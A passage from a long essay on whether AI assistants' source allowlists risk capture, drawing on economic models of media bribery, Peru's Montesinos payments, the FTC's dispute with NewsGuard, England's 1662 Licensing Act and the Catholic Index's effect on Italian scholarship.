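Disagreement about whom to trust makes it harder for one list to dominate. Opinions of public broadcasters divide along political lines in Germany, Spain, the United States and Britain, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). A list would therefore lose some users by including these broadcasters and others by leaving them out. Differences in language and subject also make a single worldwide list unlikely, and strong governments will want a say in the lists used in their own countries.

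AI may also make vetting sources cheap enough for small groups, though some services will still copy an existing list instead of making their own, as Evrópuvefur did.

Each language will most likely have a few widely used lists, and many smaller ones for people who care enough to look for them. The first half of the third premise is therefore plausible for company defaults, but much less plausible for lists that users choose. The second half, power over belief, is so far weak for news because few people depend on an assistant for news.

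### Why a more open field may not be freer

Some concentration of epistemic power is unavoidable and useful. When astronomers decided that Pluto was no longer a planet, the public accepted it without an inquiry. The Texas Law Review essay discusses the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's argument that people would believe more falsehoods without the authority of experts. The essay agrees that this authority matters, but adds that some groups have good reasons to distrust it. Black Americans who hesitated over the COVID-19 vaccine, for example, were dealing with medical institutions that had excluded and experimented on Black people. A list-keeper who relied only on established experts could share their blind spots and lose the trust of the people they had overlooked.

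Without a list, however, power often goes to whoever can pay to publish the most. People sometimes believe a claim just because they hear it repeated, and a rich individual can buy a newspaper or a platform. Suppose a fishing lobby runs 90 websites and ten independent sites cover the same subject. An assistant that picked pages at random would take nine out of ten from the lobby. An allowlist that admitted the lobby as one source among eleven would cut its share to about 9%. Real assistants rank pages, so the imbalance without a list would probably be smaller than in this example.

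In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Buzzell points out that hostile information campaigns exploit openness, and largely rejects the objection that defending against them is wrongly paternalistic. Buzzell still prefers to address the causes of disinformation instead of filtering it out, partly because filters react too slowly to a story that can spread worldwide in hours.

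The lobby example is a good argument for using an allowlist, but not for everyone using the same one. Several independently kept lists could each exclude the lobby's 90 websites, and a reader could still compare the lists when their keepers disagreed about a source. The extra lists would add little on a settled medical question, but before a referendum they would make it much harder for any one list-keeper to decide what voters find out.

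## What it costs to capture many outlets, and what it costs to capture one list

The fourth premise is that someone will capture or abuse the list-keeper's position. Even with several independent lists, someone rich or powerful could try to control them all. Whether anyone tries depends partly on what capture costs and what it is worth. Economists have modeled this for newspapers and television, and the models extend fairly easily to lists.

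### Why silence is expensive to buy from many outlets

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) describes a hypothetical politician who wants to stay in office and several news outlets that may find proof of the politician's corruption. If even one outlet publishes the proof, all voters learn of it and vote the politician out. Before any outlet publishes, the politician can secretly offer each one money to drop the story.

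The outcome depends on four quantities. The number of outlets is *n*. An outlet that publishes alone earns *a* from its audience, and outlets that publish together split that sum. Staying in office is worth *r* to the politician. For each unit of money an outlet receives, the politician must spend *t* (tau in the paper), which is 1 if nothing is lost on the way and higher if the politician has to disguise the payment or risk prosecution.

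The politician has to pay every outlet as if it were a monopolist. Each outlet would earn only *a*/*n* if they all published, but an owner who expects all the others to stay silent can refuse the money, publish alone and earn the whole of *a*, so no owner will accept less than that. Silencing them all costs *n* × *t* × *a*, which is worth paying only if it is less than *r*, so capture occurs only when *n* is below *r*/(*ta*).

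Suppose *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and *t* is 1. Nine outlets would cost 90, so the politician buys them all. Twelve would cost 120, more than the office is worth, so the politician makes no offers and the press stays free. Buying only eleven would waste money, because the twelfth would publish. If all twelve publish, each earns only about 0.83, a twelfth of what the politician would have to pay it to stay silent.

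Raising *t* protects the press, just as raising *n* does. If *t* were 2, capturing six outlets would cost 120. Besley and Prat expect *t* to be lowest for state-owned media without safeguards like the BBC's, and highest for private media with many small shareholders. Owners with other businesses are easier to reward, because a politician can help those businesses instead of handing over cash. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on car imports and subsidies for new cars.

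A politician can also reward outlets for keeping quiet by giving them exclusive interviews. This too is harder with many outlets, because an "exclusive" interview is worth little if a dozen outlets have one.

Some rough evidence fits the model. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse where ownership was concentrated. They don't claim that concentration caused either, and long tenure may itself lead to concentration, because it gives leaders more time to help friends buy newspapers.

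### What a list does to the price

This example extends Besley and Prat's model, which does not cover lists. Suppose the twelve outlets remain, but all voters now get their news through an assistant that follows a single allowlist. The list-keeper earns 20 from its audience if it lets the story through. With *t* still at 1, the politician can buy the list-keeper for 20 and no longer needs to buy the twelve outlets, which would still cost 120.

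If there were six rival lists, any of which could bring the story to voters, each list-keeper would demand 20, because each could hope to be the only honest one. Buying all six would cost the politician 120, more than the 100 the office is worth, so the lists would stay independent. Buying five lists would cost exactly what the office is worth.

This extension assumes that voters get news only through the lists, that one honest list is enough to inform them all, and that the list-keepers decide separately and care only about money. The first assumption matters most, because if voters also read the outlets directly, any of the twelve could still inform them and the politician would gain nothing by buying the list-keeper.

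The extension also assumes that a list-keeper can suppress a story, although an allowlist approves sources rather than individual stories. If all twelve outlets ran the story, the list-keeper would have to remove all twelve, and users would notice. If only one small outlet ran it, removing that outlet would be much easier, and the others might avoid similar stories to stay on the list. A list-keeper who can also exclude individual pages could suppress the story without removing any outlet.

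Even an honest list-keeper can make capture cheaper. If the list approves only eight of the twelve outlets, the politician needs to silence only those eight, which costs 80. In a version of Besley and Prat's model where outlets differ in quality, politicians pay off the few outlets that are good at investigating. Besley and Prat regard the many lesser papers as a barrier to complete capture, since one of them may also get the story. A list with high standards removes this barrier by excluding those papers.

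A list-keeper, though, may lose more than the audience for one story if it is caught. Strausz found that certifiers can resist capture if they charge high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would, because a certifier caught cheating loses that future income. Suppose the list-keeper would lose future profits of 200 if anyone exposed the deal. With a 10% chance of exposure, it would want 40 to cooperate, which the politician can easily afford. The price passes 100 only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. But a captured list-keeper can also leave out reports of its own capture, which makes exposure less likely. And if a university or volunteers give a list away, they have no profits to lose, so the list's resistance to capture depends on their integrity.

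### When more outlets are cheaper to capture

The protection that comes from having many outlets may not last as their number grows. In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) change two of Besley and Prat's assumptions and find that many poor outlets can be cheaper to capture than a few strong ones.

The first change is that most voters do not look for political news. They pick one outlet for its sport or gossip and learn about the scandal only if that outlet reports it. The politician can then leave a few outlets uncaptured, as long as at least half the voters stay uninformed.

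The other change is that profits rise faster than readership, as they can when advertisers pay for most of the news. In the example below, an outlet that doubles its readership quadruples its profit. Conversely, an outlet that stands to gain only a few readers from a scoop will sell its silence very cheaply.

In one of Trombetta and Rossignoli's simulations, 40% of voters look for political news, and the office is worth 1. Their formula gives these costs:

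| Outlets | Outlets the politician must silence | Readership of an outlet that accepts | Readership if it refuses | Total cost of capture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 20% | 60% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 52% | 1.28 |
| 6 | 5 | 10% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 12 | 10 | 5% | 18% | 0.31 |

With five outlets, the politician has to silence all of them. An outlet that refused would win all the politically interested readers, so its silence is expensive, and silencing all five costs more than the office is worth. With six, the politician can let one outlet publish, because it informs only the interested 40% of voters and a sixth of the rest. That is exactly half of all voters, and the model gives ties to the politician. Any other outlet that refused would have to share the interested readers with the one already publishing, so it would gain much less by refusing, and the total cost falls by more than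 two thirds. The politician can therefore afford capture when there are three or six outlets, but not four or five.

The cost keeps falling towards zero as outlets multiply only with both changes. If most voters looked for political news, the politician would have to silence every outlet, as in the original model. If profits were only proportional to readership, the total cost would level off.

There is little evidence on which model is closer to the truth. In another version of the paper, Trombetta and Rossignoli studied Europe's switch to digital television, which made room for more channels, and found that the switch reduced the media's freedom from political influence. They also cite research finding that the arrival of a competitor cut an existing French local newspaper's circulation by nearly 20%. Dragomir notes that captured media systems often keep dozens or even hundreds of outlets.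 These findings are a good reason not to judge a country's press by its number of outlets, though they don't prove that more competition generally leads to capture.

The same goes for lists, because most people keep the default settings of their assistant, much as the uninterested voters in the model keep their usual outlet. If silencing four of six lists would leave most voters uninformed, capture would cost at most 80 instead of 120. A hundred lists run by hobbyists would offer little protection if each had few users and no money. A defence that relies on many lists needs several that have both enough income to refuse a bribe and enough users who don't follow politics.

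### What Peru's intelligence chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and the media. He kept receipts and filmed many of the meetings so that nobody could safely turn on him. Economists rarely learn the price of a bribe, but *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what each group cost in the last three years of the regime.

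| Group | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million |

A television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician or judge. The figures for judges are partly guesswork because the records are incomplete.

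Channel 2's contract ran from November 1999 to 9 April 2000, in the months before a presidential election. In return for $500,000 a month, the channel's owners agreed to go through the news with Montesinos every day before it aired. They could not broadcast an interview with any candidate without written approval, and Montesinos could veto any journalist. The penalty for late payment was 1% a day for the first week and 5% a day after that. The contract called Montesinos only "the Contractor", and he kept the sole copy.

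McMillan and Zoido explain the difference in price much as Besley and Prat would. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority in Congress, so Montesinos needed only some of the 69 opposition members. He paid twelve to switch sides and five more to act as informants. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. Because Montesinos could always turn to somebody else, no single politician or judge could ask for much. But any one popular television channel could expose him, so he needed them all, and each owner could demand a high price. The owners were also much richer than the judges, which may explain part of the difference in price, although their channels were deep in debt.

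A list-keeper whose five-member board decides by majority resembles the Supreme Court, because an outsider needs only three votes to control it. Capture is harder if any member can publish a dissent that users will see, because the outsider then has to silence all five.

Montesinos did not buy Channel N, a small cable channel with tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound newspaper whose owners cared a great deal about its reputation, so they might have refused him. He may also have thought the channel was too small to matter. In one recording he dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people.

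In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change parties. Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos ordered the other channels to play the story down, but they soon began showing the tape too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Fujimori's government collapsed less than four months after he had won a third term.

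Montesinos had left some outlets free, as the politician in Trombetta and Rossignoli's model can. In the model, bought outlets stay bought, but in Peru they stopped cooperating with him once Channel N had shown the Kouri video. A small list that had not been captured might likewise end a cover-up if it brought people evidence that striking. It would probably do less against a slant that built up over months without leaving a single piece of proof.

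### Capture without a bribe

Montesinos could also control the media without paying anyone. In 1997 Channel 2 began to report on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The government stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. The takeover set off protests in Lima and a resolution of condemnation in the US House of Representatives, but the government was willing to accept the political damage.

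**Threats of regulation** can influence a list-keeper without a change of owner. Governments have long used licences to pressure broadcasters. A recent American case involves NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the company in May 2025 to hand over records of its methods, communications and employees going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages. The FTC also approved a merger between two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

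NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling this retaliation for its journalism. The FTC rejected that charge when it ruled on NewsGuard's objections to the demand. The FTC dropped the demand in April, after three more advertising companies accepted similar terms in a settlement that it presented as an end to collusion between agencies (FTC, 2026). A judge then refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reported that NewsGuard's appeal came before a higher court in October.

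The FTC pressured NewsGuard by imposing terms on a few large customers, without having to tell it how to rate anyone. Such pressure is much easier to apply when a list-keeper gets most of its income from a few large customers rather than thousands of readers. Courts can make it harder to apply. In August 2025 a federal judge halted an FTC investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that "retaliatory animus" had motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). But going to court takes money and time, and a list-keeper that couldn't afford lawyers might quietly raise a few scores instead.

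**Lobbying by sources** played a part in the same dispute. NewsGuard (2026) alleges in its complaint that the merger condition came at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative outlet unhappy with its low rating. According to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, the clause was missing from the draft order, and Newsmax filed a 14-page comment asking the FTC to make the order cover NewsGuard. Sources already on an allowlist have a different motive to lobby, because each newcomer competes with them for readers. They know the list-keeper's staff and can warn of declining standards, while an excluded newspaper may not know that a decision is coming. Publishing every submission makes this kind of lobbying harder, because rivals and journalists can see who asked for what. A right of appeal to people who don't depend on the listed sources for money also makes it harder.

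The form of the list may matter too. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier is less exposed to capture if it reveals less precise information, because this limits the bribes that others can profitably offer. That may favour a plain list of approved sources over scores from 0 to 100, since a source that has already passed gains nothing by paying for a few extra points. A source just below the threshold would still gain by paying for approval. The argument also doesn't justify secret criteria, because outsiders need to know the criteria to notice a corrupt decision.

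**Ownership** gives lasting control for a single payment. Dragomir describes owners who accept losses on a news business because the government rewards them with contracts, legal protection or other favours. In Russia, the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the independent channel NTV in 2001, after tax investigations helped drive the channel's owner into exile. A list-keeper is harder to take over if it has many small owners or belongs to a foundation whose rules forbid a sale. It is also harder to take over if its owners have no other business with the state. The buyer gets less for the money if users hear about the sale and can easily move to another list.

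Governments can get some of the same control by paying for advertising. The Peruvian state became the country's biggest advertiser in the late 1990s. According to *Media capture II*, by MDIF, a fund that invests in independent media, weak laws make such control easier, for example by letting officials place smaller orders without open bidding or by not requiring them to publish what they spend. A list-keeper that relied on state grants would be open to the same pressure. Fixed-term grants awarded by published criteria would make it harder for the government to apply that pressure.

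**Technical compromise** lets an attacker capture a list without help from anyone at the list-keeper. An attacker could steal a password and add a site, or buy the lapsed web address of a closed newspaper that is still on the list. The difficulty depends mainly on the list-keeper's security, so a respected list with a careless administrator could be the easiest of all to capture. Requiring two people to approve each change makes a break-in harder, and a public record of changes helps people discover one. Regular checks on who controls each listed address would reveal that the newspaper's address had changed hands.

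A list-keeper may distort the list to serve its own interests, without any outside pressure. An AI company could favour publishers that have licensing deals with it, or leave out a site that investigates its data centres. *Silence the Media or the Story?* (Louis-Sidois and Mougin, 2020) distinguishes between influencing a journalistic investigation and paying to suppress the finished story. Similarly, a list-keeper can remove a critical source, which people may notice, or never assess it, which looks the same as an ordinary backlog. Publishing the waiting list, with the date of each application, would make such delays riskier for the list-keeper. Separating the people who choose sources from those who negotiate the company's deals would also help.

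Rival lists hinder some of these methods much more than others. An outsider who wants to buy six list-keepers has to find six willing sellers, and an AI company that abuses its own list has no control over the other five. But one regulation can bind all six keepers, and one break-in can corrupt all six lists if they copy from the same database. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a single default list whose keeper depends on the government or a few large customers. It is much weaker for several well-funded lists with separate owners, as long as the courts will protect them.

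## Press licensing in early modern England and book censorship in Italy

A government doesn't need to bribe a list-keeper it appoints. The English government appointed the people who approved books for most of the years between 1662 and 1695, when the law required official approval before anyone could print one. The Catholic Church's list of banned books was in force over the same period and long afterwards, and two economists have estimated how much it harmed Italian scholarship. Both cases are mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that someone will capture or abuse the list-keeper's position.

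### What the Act of 1662 required

Charles II returned from exile in 1660, after nearly two decades of civil war and republican rule. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) quotes the king's message to Parliament that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the rebellion. Nine days later, Parliament passed the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, which set up one allowlist of books and another of printers.

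Anyone who wrote a history of the civil war had to take the manuscript to a Secretary of State, who licensed books on history and politics. Senior judges licensed law books. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed nearly everything else, including theology, medicine and philosophy. The licenser certified that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners, and kept a copy to catch any later changes. The licence appeared at the front of the book with the licenser's name.

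The author or publisher then had to enter the book in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. According to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, the Crown had given the company control of English printing in 1557, when it had 97 members.

Under England's Licensing Act of 1662, few people could lawfully print books. The Act let the number of master printers fall to twenty as existing ones died, excluding the king's and universities' printers. Most could run only two presses, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London filled any vacancy. Each printer gave a bond of £300 as a promise to print nothing unlicensed. Even carpenters had to tell the Stationers' Company before building a press. Together these rules confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge. Foreign books could normally enter only through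 London, where a member of the company and a scholar chosen by the bishops watched the crates being opened.

The company's officers could search the house or shop of anyone in the printing and book trades whom they suspected of illegal printing, as long as they took a constable. Royal messengers with a warrant could do the same. Searching a peer's house, or the house of someone outside those trades, required a special warrant from the king or a Secretary of State. A convicted printer lost the right to work for three years, and for life after a second offence. The Act also obliged master printers to hire unemployed journeymen, because Parliament thought printers without work were the ones who printed secretly "in corners".

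Much of the Act of 1662 came from a decree issued in 1637 by the Star Chamber, a royal court. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that printers and authors who broke the Star Chamber's rules could be mutilated. The Act ruled out mutilation as a punishment.

### The bargain with the Stationers' Company

The government got a small number of workshops to watch and the help of people who knew the trade. In return, the company's members got protection from new competitors and from imported English books, and the exclusive right to print whatever they had entered in the register. The fine for piracy was six shillings and eightpence per copy, and the owner of the right could claim half. Deazley calls the Act the last time English law formally tied censorship to the company's economic interests.

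The bargain was weak because the company cared more about piracy than about sedition. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, argued in 1663 that the law expected the stationers to prosecute their own agents and "to Punish Themselves". Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, reports L'Estrange's evidence that no bookseller had been fined since the king's return, and only one had been prosecuted. Parliament had faced the same problem in 1643. In its licensing order of that year, whose text appears in *Speech For The Liberty Of Unlicensed Printing*, it complained that some stationers were pirating the books of colleagues who had informed on them.

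The pamphlet helped L'Estrange become Surveyor of the Press, whose job was to find illegal printers. As payment, the government gave him the exclusive right to publish newssheets and other short narratives. Every unlicensed newssheet he had to investigate therefore also competed with his own business.

### Selective enforcement, and a lapse of six years

Most publications carried no licence. A historian who examined 458 items printed in 1668 found one on only 52, Kazan reports. Some of the rest were exempt, such as royal proclamations, but even people who wrote harmless pamphlets often didn't bother to apply. Licensers were unpaid and frequently didn't read a submission to the end. One of them, Edmund Bohun, complained of having to read for six or eight hours a day.

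Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license everything. It used a missing licence as grounds for acting against publications it disliked for other reasons. This made the system more arbitrary than a strict one would have been, because officials could choose which of the many offenders to punish. The bookseller Francis Smith claimed to have been a prisoner forty times in 24 years. The limits on where people could print worked much better, and nobody set up a press outside the four permitted places until 1695.

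The Act lapsed in 1679 during a panic over the Popish Plot, a Catholic conspiracy to murder Charles II that Titus Oates had made up. The Whigs, who wanted to keep Charles's Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne, needed the opposition press and refused to renew the Act. By March 1681 there were 23 periodicals, many of them full of anti-Catholic stories. Charles fought back with proclamations and trials, while L'Estrange started a newspaper to argue the king's case. By August 1684 only four periodicals were left, although the Licensing Act had not yet returned, so a determined government could evidently silence most of the press without it.

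In 1679 the writer Charles Blount warned that a bad ruler's licensers would approve books against the people's interests and ban those that defended their liberty. James largely proved him right after he became king in 1685 and a friendly Parliament revived the Act. Parliament had designed the system to protect the Church of England, but within 25 years James was using it against that Church. In 1686 the Stationers' Company seized copies of a book on the differences between the Church of England and the Church of Rome, and the king's printer produced Catholic works.

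Licensing continued after James II lost the throne in 1688. The Whig licenser James Fraser lost his post after approving a book that offended the Tories. Bohun, a Tory, replaced him but lasted less than a year. Parliament had Bohun dismissed in 1693 for approving a tract by Blount, which argued that the new king, William III, ruled by right of conquest. A licenser who wanted to keep the job therefore had good reason to refuse anything doubtful.

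### Milton's objections and Locke's

Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), the best-known attack on licensing, predates the Act and responded to the order of 1643. In Kazan's summary, Milton blamed licensing on the Inquisition, a damaging charge in a Protestant country. He also argued that learned people need to read all kinds of books, including heretical ones, and that God gave them reason so that they could judge for themselves. A licenser's arbitrary decisions, he thought, would suppress well-meaning authors and deprive the public of useful books. He added that licensing wouldn't improve morals, since people pick up bad habits from every sort of pastime, and the state would have to regulate all of those too.

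Milton's most famous claim, that truth will defeat falsehood in a free and open encounter, is the weakest part of the case against allowlists today. A debate is hardly open if one operator is posing as thousands of people, and participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing which of an AI's claims were false. The careers of Fraser and Bohun support another objection, that licensers are arbitrary, which doesn't depend on truth winning.

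Instead of licensing, Milton wanted every book registered under the name of its printer, and preferably its author too, so that the courts could act against harmful books after publication. Some members of the House of Lords proposed much the same in 1693. This approach works only if the courts can reach the person responsible. Someone who runs a swarm of AI personas may live abroad and can invent as many names as the law requires. Milton also did not oppose censorship consistently. He would not tolerate Catholic publications, and he later worked as a licenser.

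The philosopher John Locke wrote a critique of the Act in the winter of 1694–95 for Edward Clarke, a friend in the House of Commons. Locke thought that words such as "heretical" and "offensive" would mean whatever a licenser wanted, and that a licenser might find it heretical to say the earth moves. He argued that people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and should answer for it as they would for speech.

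More than half of the critique, however, was about the price and quality of books. The company had exclusive rights to many Latin classics, which it printed badly and sold at high prices while the law kept out better foreign editions. Locke found it absurd that anyone could own the works of authors who had died before Europe had printing. He suggested that rights to the works of living authors might last 50 or 70 years. The monopoly affected him personally, because he had wanted a friend to print his own edition of Aesop.

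Deazley concludes that arguments like these had little to do with freedom of speech. Kazan replies that the monopoly can't be separated from the censorship. Kazan is more convincing on this point, because L'Estrange had proposed reducing the number of printers to curb sedition. Locke was attacking privileges that the government gave the company in return for its help with censorship.

### How licensing ended

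The Commons refused to renew the Act in February 1695. When the Lords tried to restore it in April, the Commons sent them eighteen reasons against it, which are in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. About two thirds of the reasons concern the book trade. The Commons objected that imported books might rot at the customs house while their owner waited for the bishops to send a scholar, and that a smith had to report making ironwork for a press but might not know what the iron was for. They also saw no reason for a clause that exempted a single printer, John Streater, from the whole Act.

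The Commons also objected to the power to search people's houses by day or night, as some of the Lords had two years earlier. Another complaint was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons used James II as an example, evidently meaning that under him the word would have covered books against Catholicism. But they did not claim a general right to print in any of their eighteen reasons. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

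From 1694 the law required an election at least every three years, so each party had to expect that its opponents would soon choose the licensers. The government could also prosecute printers for treason. In 1693 it charged the printer William Anderton with treason for pamphlets supporting the exiled James, and executed him.

The press grew quickly after licensing ended. According to Kazan, London had 50 printing presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later. A printer was working in Bristol before the end of May 1695, and presses followed in Shrewsbury and Exeter. The official *London Gazette* had been the only newspaper, but three competitors were circulating widely by the end of the year. Newspapers sold 44,000 copies a week by 1704, and about two dozen were appearing outside London by the mid-1720s. The end of licensing made this growth legal but was not its only cause. Nine general elections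 between 1695 and 1713 each created demand for political news.

Governments kept trying to control the press. *Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, a 1693 pamphlet that Kazan attributes to James Harrington, predicted that without the Act they would have to use "strains of Law and Power" to suppress libels. Ministers did turn to selective prosecutions after publication, and used writers such as Daniel Defoe to make their case. In 1712 Parliament added a stamp duty, which taxed newspapers by the sheet and made them more expensive. Authors and booksellers got a separate copyright law in 1710, so protecting their property no longer depended on censorship. Prosecution and taxes could still ruin a newspaper, but they rarely kept a particular story from reaching its first readers.

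### The problem the licensers were trying to solve

The supporters of licensing feared real dangers. England had recently been through a civil war, and in the 1690s James's allies threatened to invade. The Popish Plot was a hoax that spread widely in print, and Bohun blamed the free press of those years for many deaths. Even Defoe, who thought licensers might suppress political opposition, complained in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* of the "prodigious looseness of the Pen".

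The pamphlet attributed to Harrington contains the best argument for checking texts in advance. Searches had to take place while a libel was still being printed, because once it was on sale the author had achieved his aim. The same is true of a false story released two days before a referendum, since no later trial can change the vote.

The pamphlet also reports that two printers working for the University of Oxford had produced Bibles with missing passages, thousands of errors and "the change of Negatives into Affirmatives". A reader with no other copy could not have known which verses to trust.

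But licensing did not reliably prevent either problem. Oates began telling his story in 1678, while the Act was still in force. The faulty Bibles came from printers the university had authorised. When Louis XIV's persecution of French Protestants shocked the rest of Protestant Europe, the *London Gazette* did not mention it, because James supported Louis. Approval meant that the authorities found a text acceptable, but not necessarily that it was accurate.

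### What the Index cost Italian scholars

The Catholic Church's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, or Index of Forbidden Books, first appeared in Rome in 1559, and the last edition came out in 1948. It was a blocklist of books and authors that Catholics could not read, and it could be haphazard. *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024) reports that in the late nineteenth century the office in charge examined only books that someone had complained about, so similar books circulated freely. The Church also had a licensing system, which required permission before printing. Blount called this practice an "old relique of Popery" when he attacked the English version.

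Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected data on nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked which scholars had works on the Index.

| Period | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Median publications per scholar, Britain and Ireland | Italian scholars with banned works |
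|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 5% |

The first two rows include authors whom the Church banned after their deaths. At first the Index mostly affected the best-known scholars. The median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar among those active in 1470–1539, and about six times as many among those active in 1680–1749. One explanation is that talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, a capable mathematician in seventeenth-century Rome, gave up mathematics for church law.

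To separate this effect from the direct loss of books, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model with two kinds of book, "compliant" and "revolutionary". Each generation reads some of the previous generation's books, keeps the best of each kind and adds new ideas. Every author then offers a printer one project of each kind, and the printer publishes whichever is worth more. Censorship hides a share β of the revolutionary books from the next generation. Authors then have fewer good revolutionary books to build on, so their revolutionary projects are worth less relative to their compliant ones, and printers publish more of the compliant ones.

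In the model, *m* is the share of authors who publish revolutionary work and β is the rate of censorship. The odds *m*/(1 − *m*) in the next generation equal the current odds squared, multiplied by (1 − β). The odds are squared because the more common kind of book also improves faster. Without censorship, revolutionary work spreads if it starts above 50% and dies out if it starts below. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate β at 18%, which raises the tipping point to about 55%. They put Italy's share at 52% before the Index, so even this moderate rate of censorship was enough to reverse the trend. By 1680–1749 the share had fallen to 29%. Without censorship, it would have reached 62%.

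The main estimate is that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher, at 6.0 instead of 4.2. Censorship therefore lowered this average by about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the gap of 1.8 means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. The count includes every later edition, so it reflects how long people kept reprinting a scholar's work as well as how much the scholar wrote. Other versions of the model gave estimates between 27% and 59%, compared with the main estimate of 43%. About half of the effect came from the move to safe subjects, and the rest from the loss of books to build on.

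Italy also became poorer over these centuries, but in the model, keeping incomes steady would have raised the same average by only 12%. The size of the censorship effect is still uncertain because Italy started so close to the tipping point. If the true share had been 49%, revolutionary work would have died out even without the Index.

Blasutto and de la Croix tested their model on Britain by setting censorship to zero, and it roughly reproduced the growth of British scholarship. But England required licences for most of the seventeenth century, and British scholars had their highest median in 1610–1679. The licensing requirement evidently didn't prevent a scientific boom. Weak enforcement is a likely reason, since few of the items printed in 1668 had a licence. English licensers may also have cared less about astronomy than about politics. The Italian estimate therefore shows what determined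 censorship of ideas might do, and shouldn't be read as the effect of every approval system.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An English printer who defied the Act could go to prison, whereas a website that an AI company leaves off its default allowlist stays online, and its owner faces neither prison nor a house search. The comparison is much closer for lists that the law requires or a state enforces on its network. One lesson from 1668 does apply to voluntary lists. If many approved sources break the official criteria, a list-keeper can remove an unwelcome one for a fault that it overlooks in the others. Consistent enforcement sounds stricter, but it protects sources from this.

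The Act also depended on the small number of printers, which it helped to keep small. There were only twenty master printers outside the royal and university presses, so officials knew where to look. AI has made publishing cheaper than ever, so a modern government could not control the supply of text by licensing websites one at a time. There are far fewer AI assistants than websites, and a closer equivalent of the Act would be a law that allowed only a few companies to run assistants, protected those companies from new competitors and made them follow an official list. Each company would then have a financial reason to defend the list, as the stationers did. A list that one company adopts on its own lacks the legal monopoly that made the English bargain work.

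AI companies that keep allowlists are no more neutral than the Stationers' Company, because they have paid deals with some publishers and lawsuits with others. They also share the licensers' reason for caution, since a false answer from an obscure website will embarrass a company more than failing to cite a good one. But an assistant that excludes too much may lose users to a competitor. Customers of the Stationers' Company had no other lawful source for the books it controlled, and the Commons complained about the resulting prices and errors.

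Readers can get around an allowlist much more easily than they could get around early modern censorship. In England, they had to find unlicensed pamphlets or smuggled editions, although the Act punished those who made and sold these, not those who read them. In Italy, reading a banned book could lead to excommunication. Today, someone who distrusts an assistant's sources can open another website in seconds. However, people in the 1680s knew that the government controlled the press, while a user may not know that an assistant has an allowlist.

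The Italian findings point to a harm that this way out would not prevent. Ricci stopped working on mathematics, so his readers lost the work he might have done rather than access to a forbidden book. Writers could likewise avoid certain subjects if they came to depend on an allowlist for most of their readers, though that is unlikely while only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. If it did happen, checking the list for missing sources would not reveal the loss, because the sources would still be listed but would no longer cover those subjects.

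## Broadcast licences and the argument from scarcity

Nobody in England has needed a licence to print since 1695, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects American newspapers from such controls. Yet the US government has chosen who may broadcast since 1927. Its main justification is that the airwaves have too little room for everyone who wants to use them. People could defend allowlists in a similar way, because readers' attention is limited too.

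### Why radio needed licences

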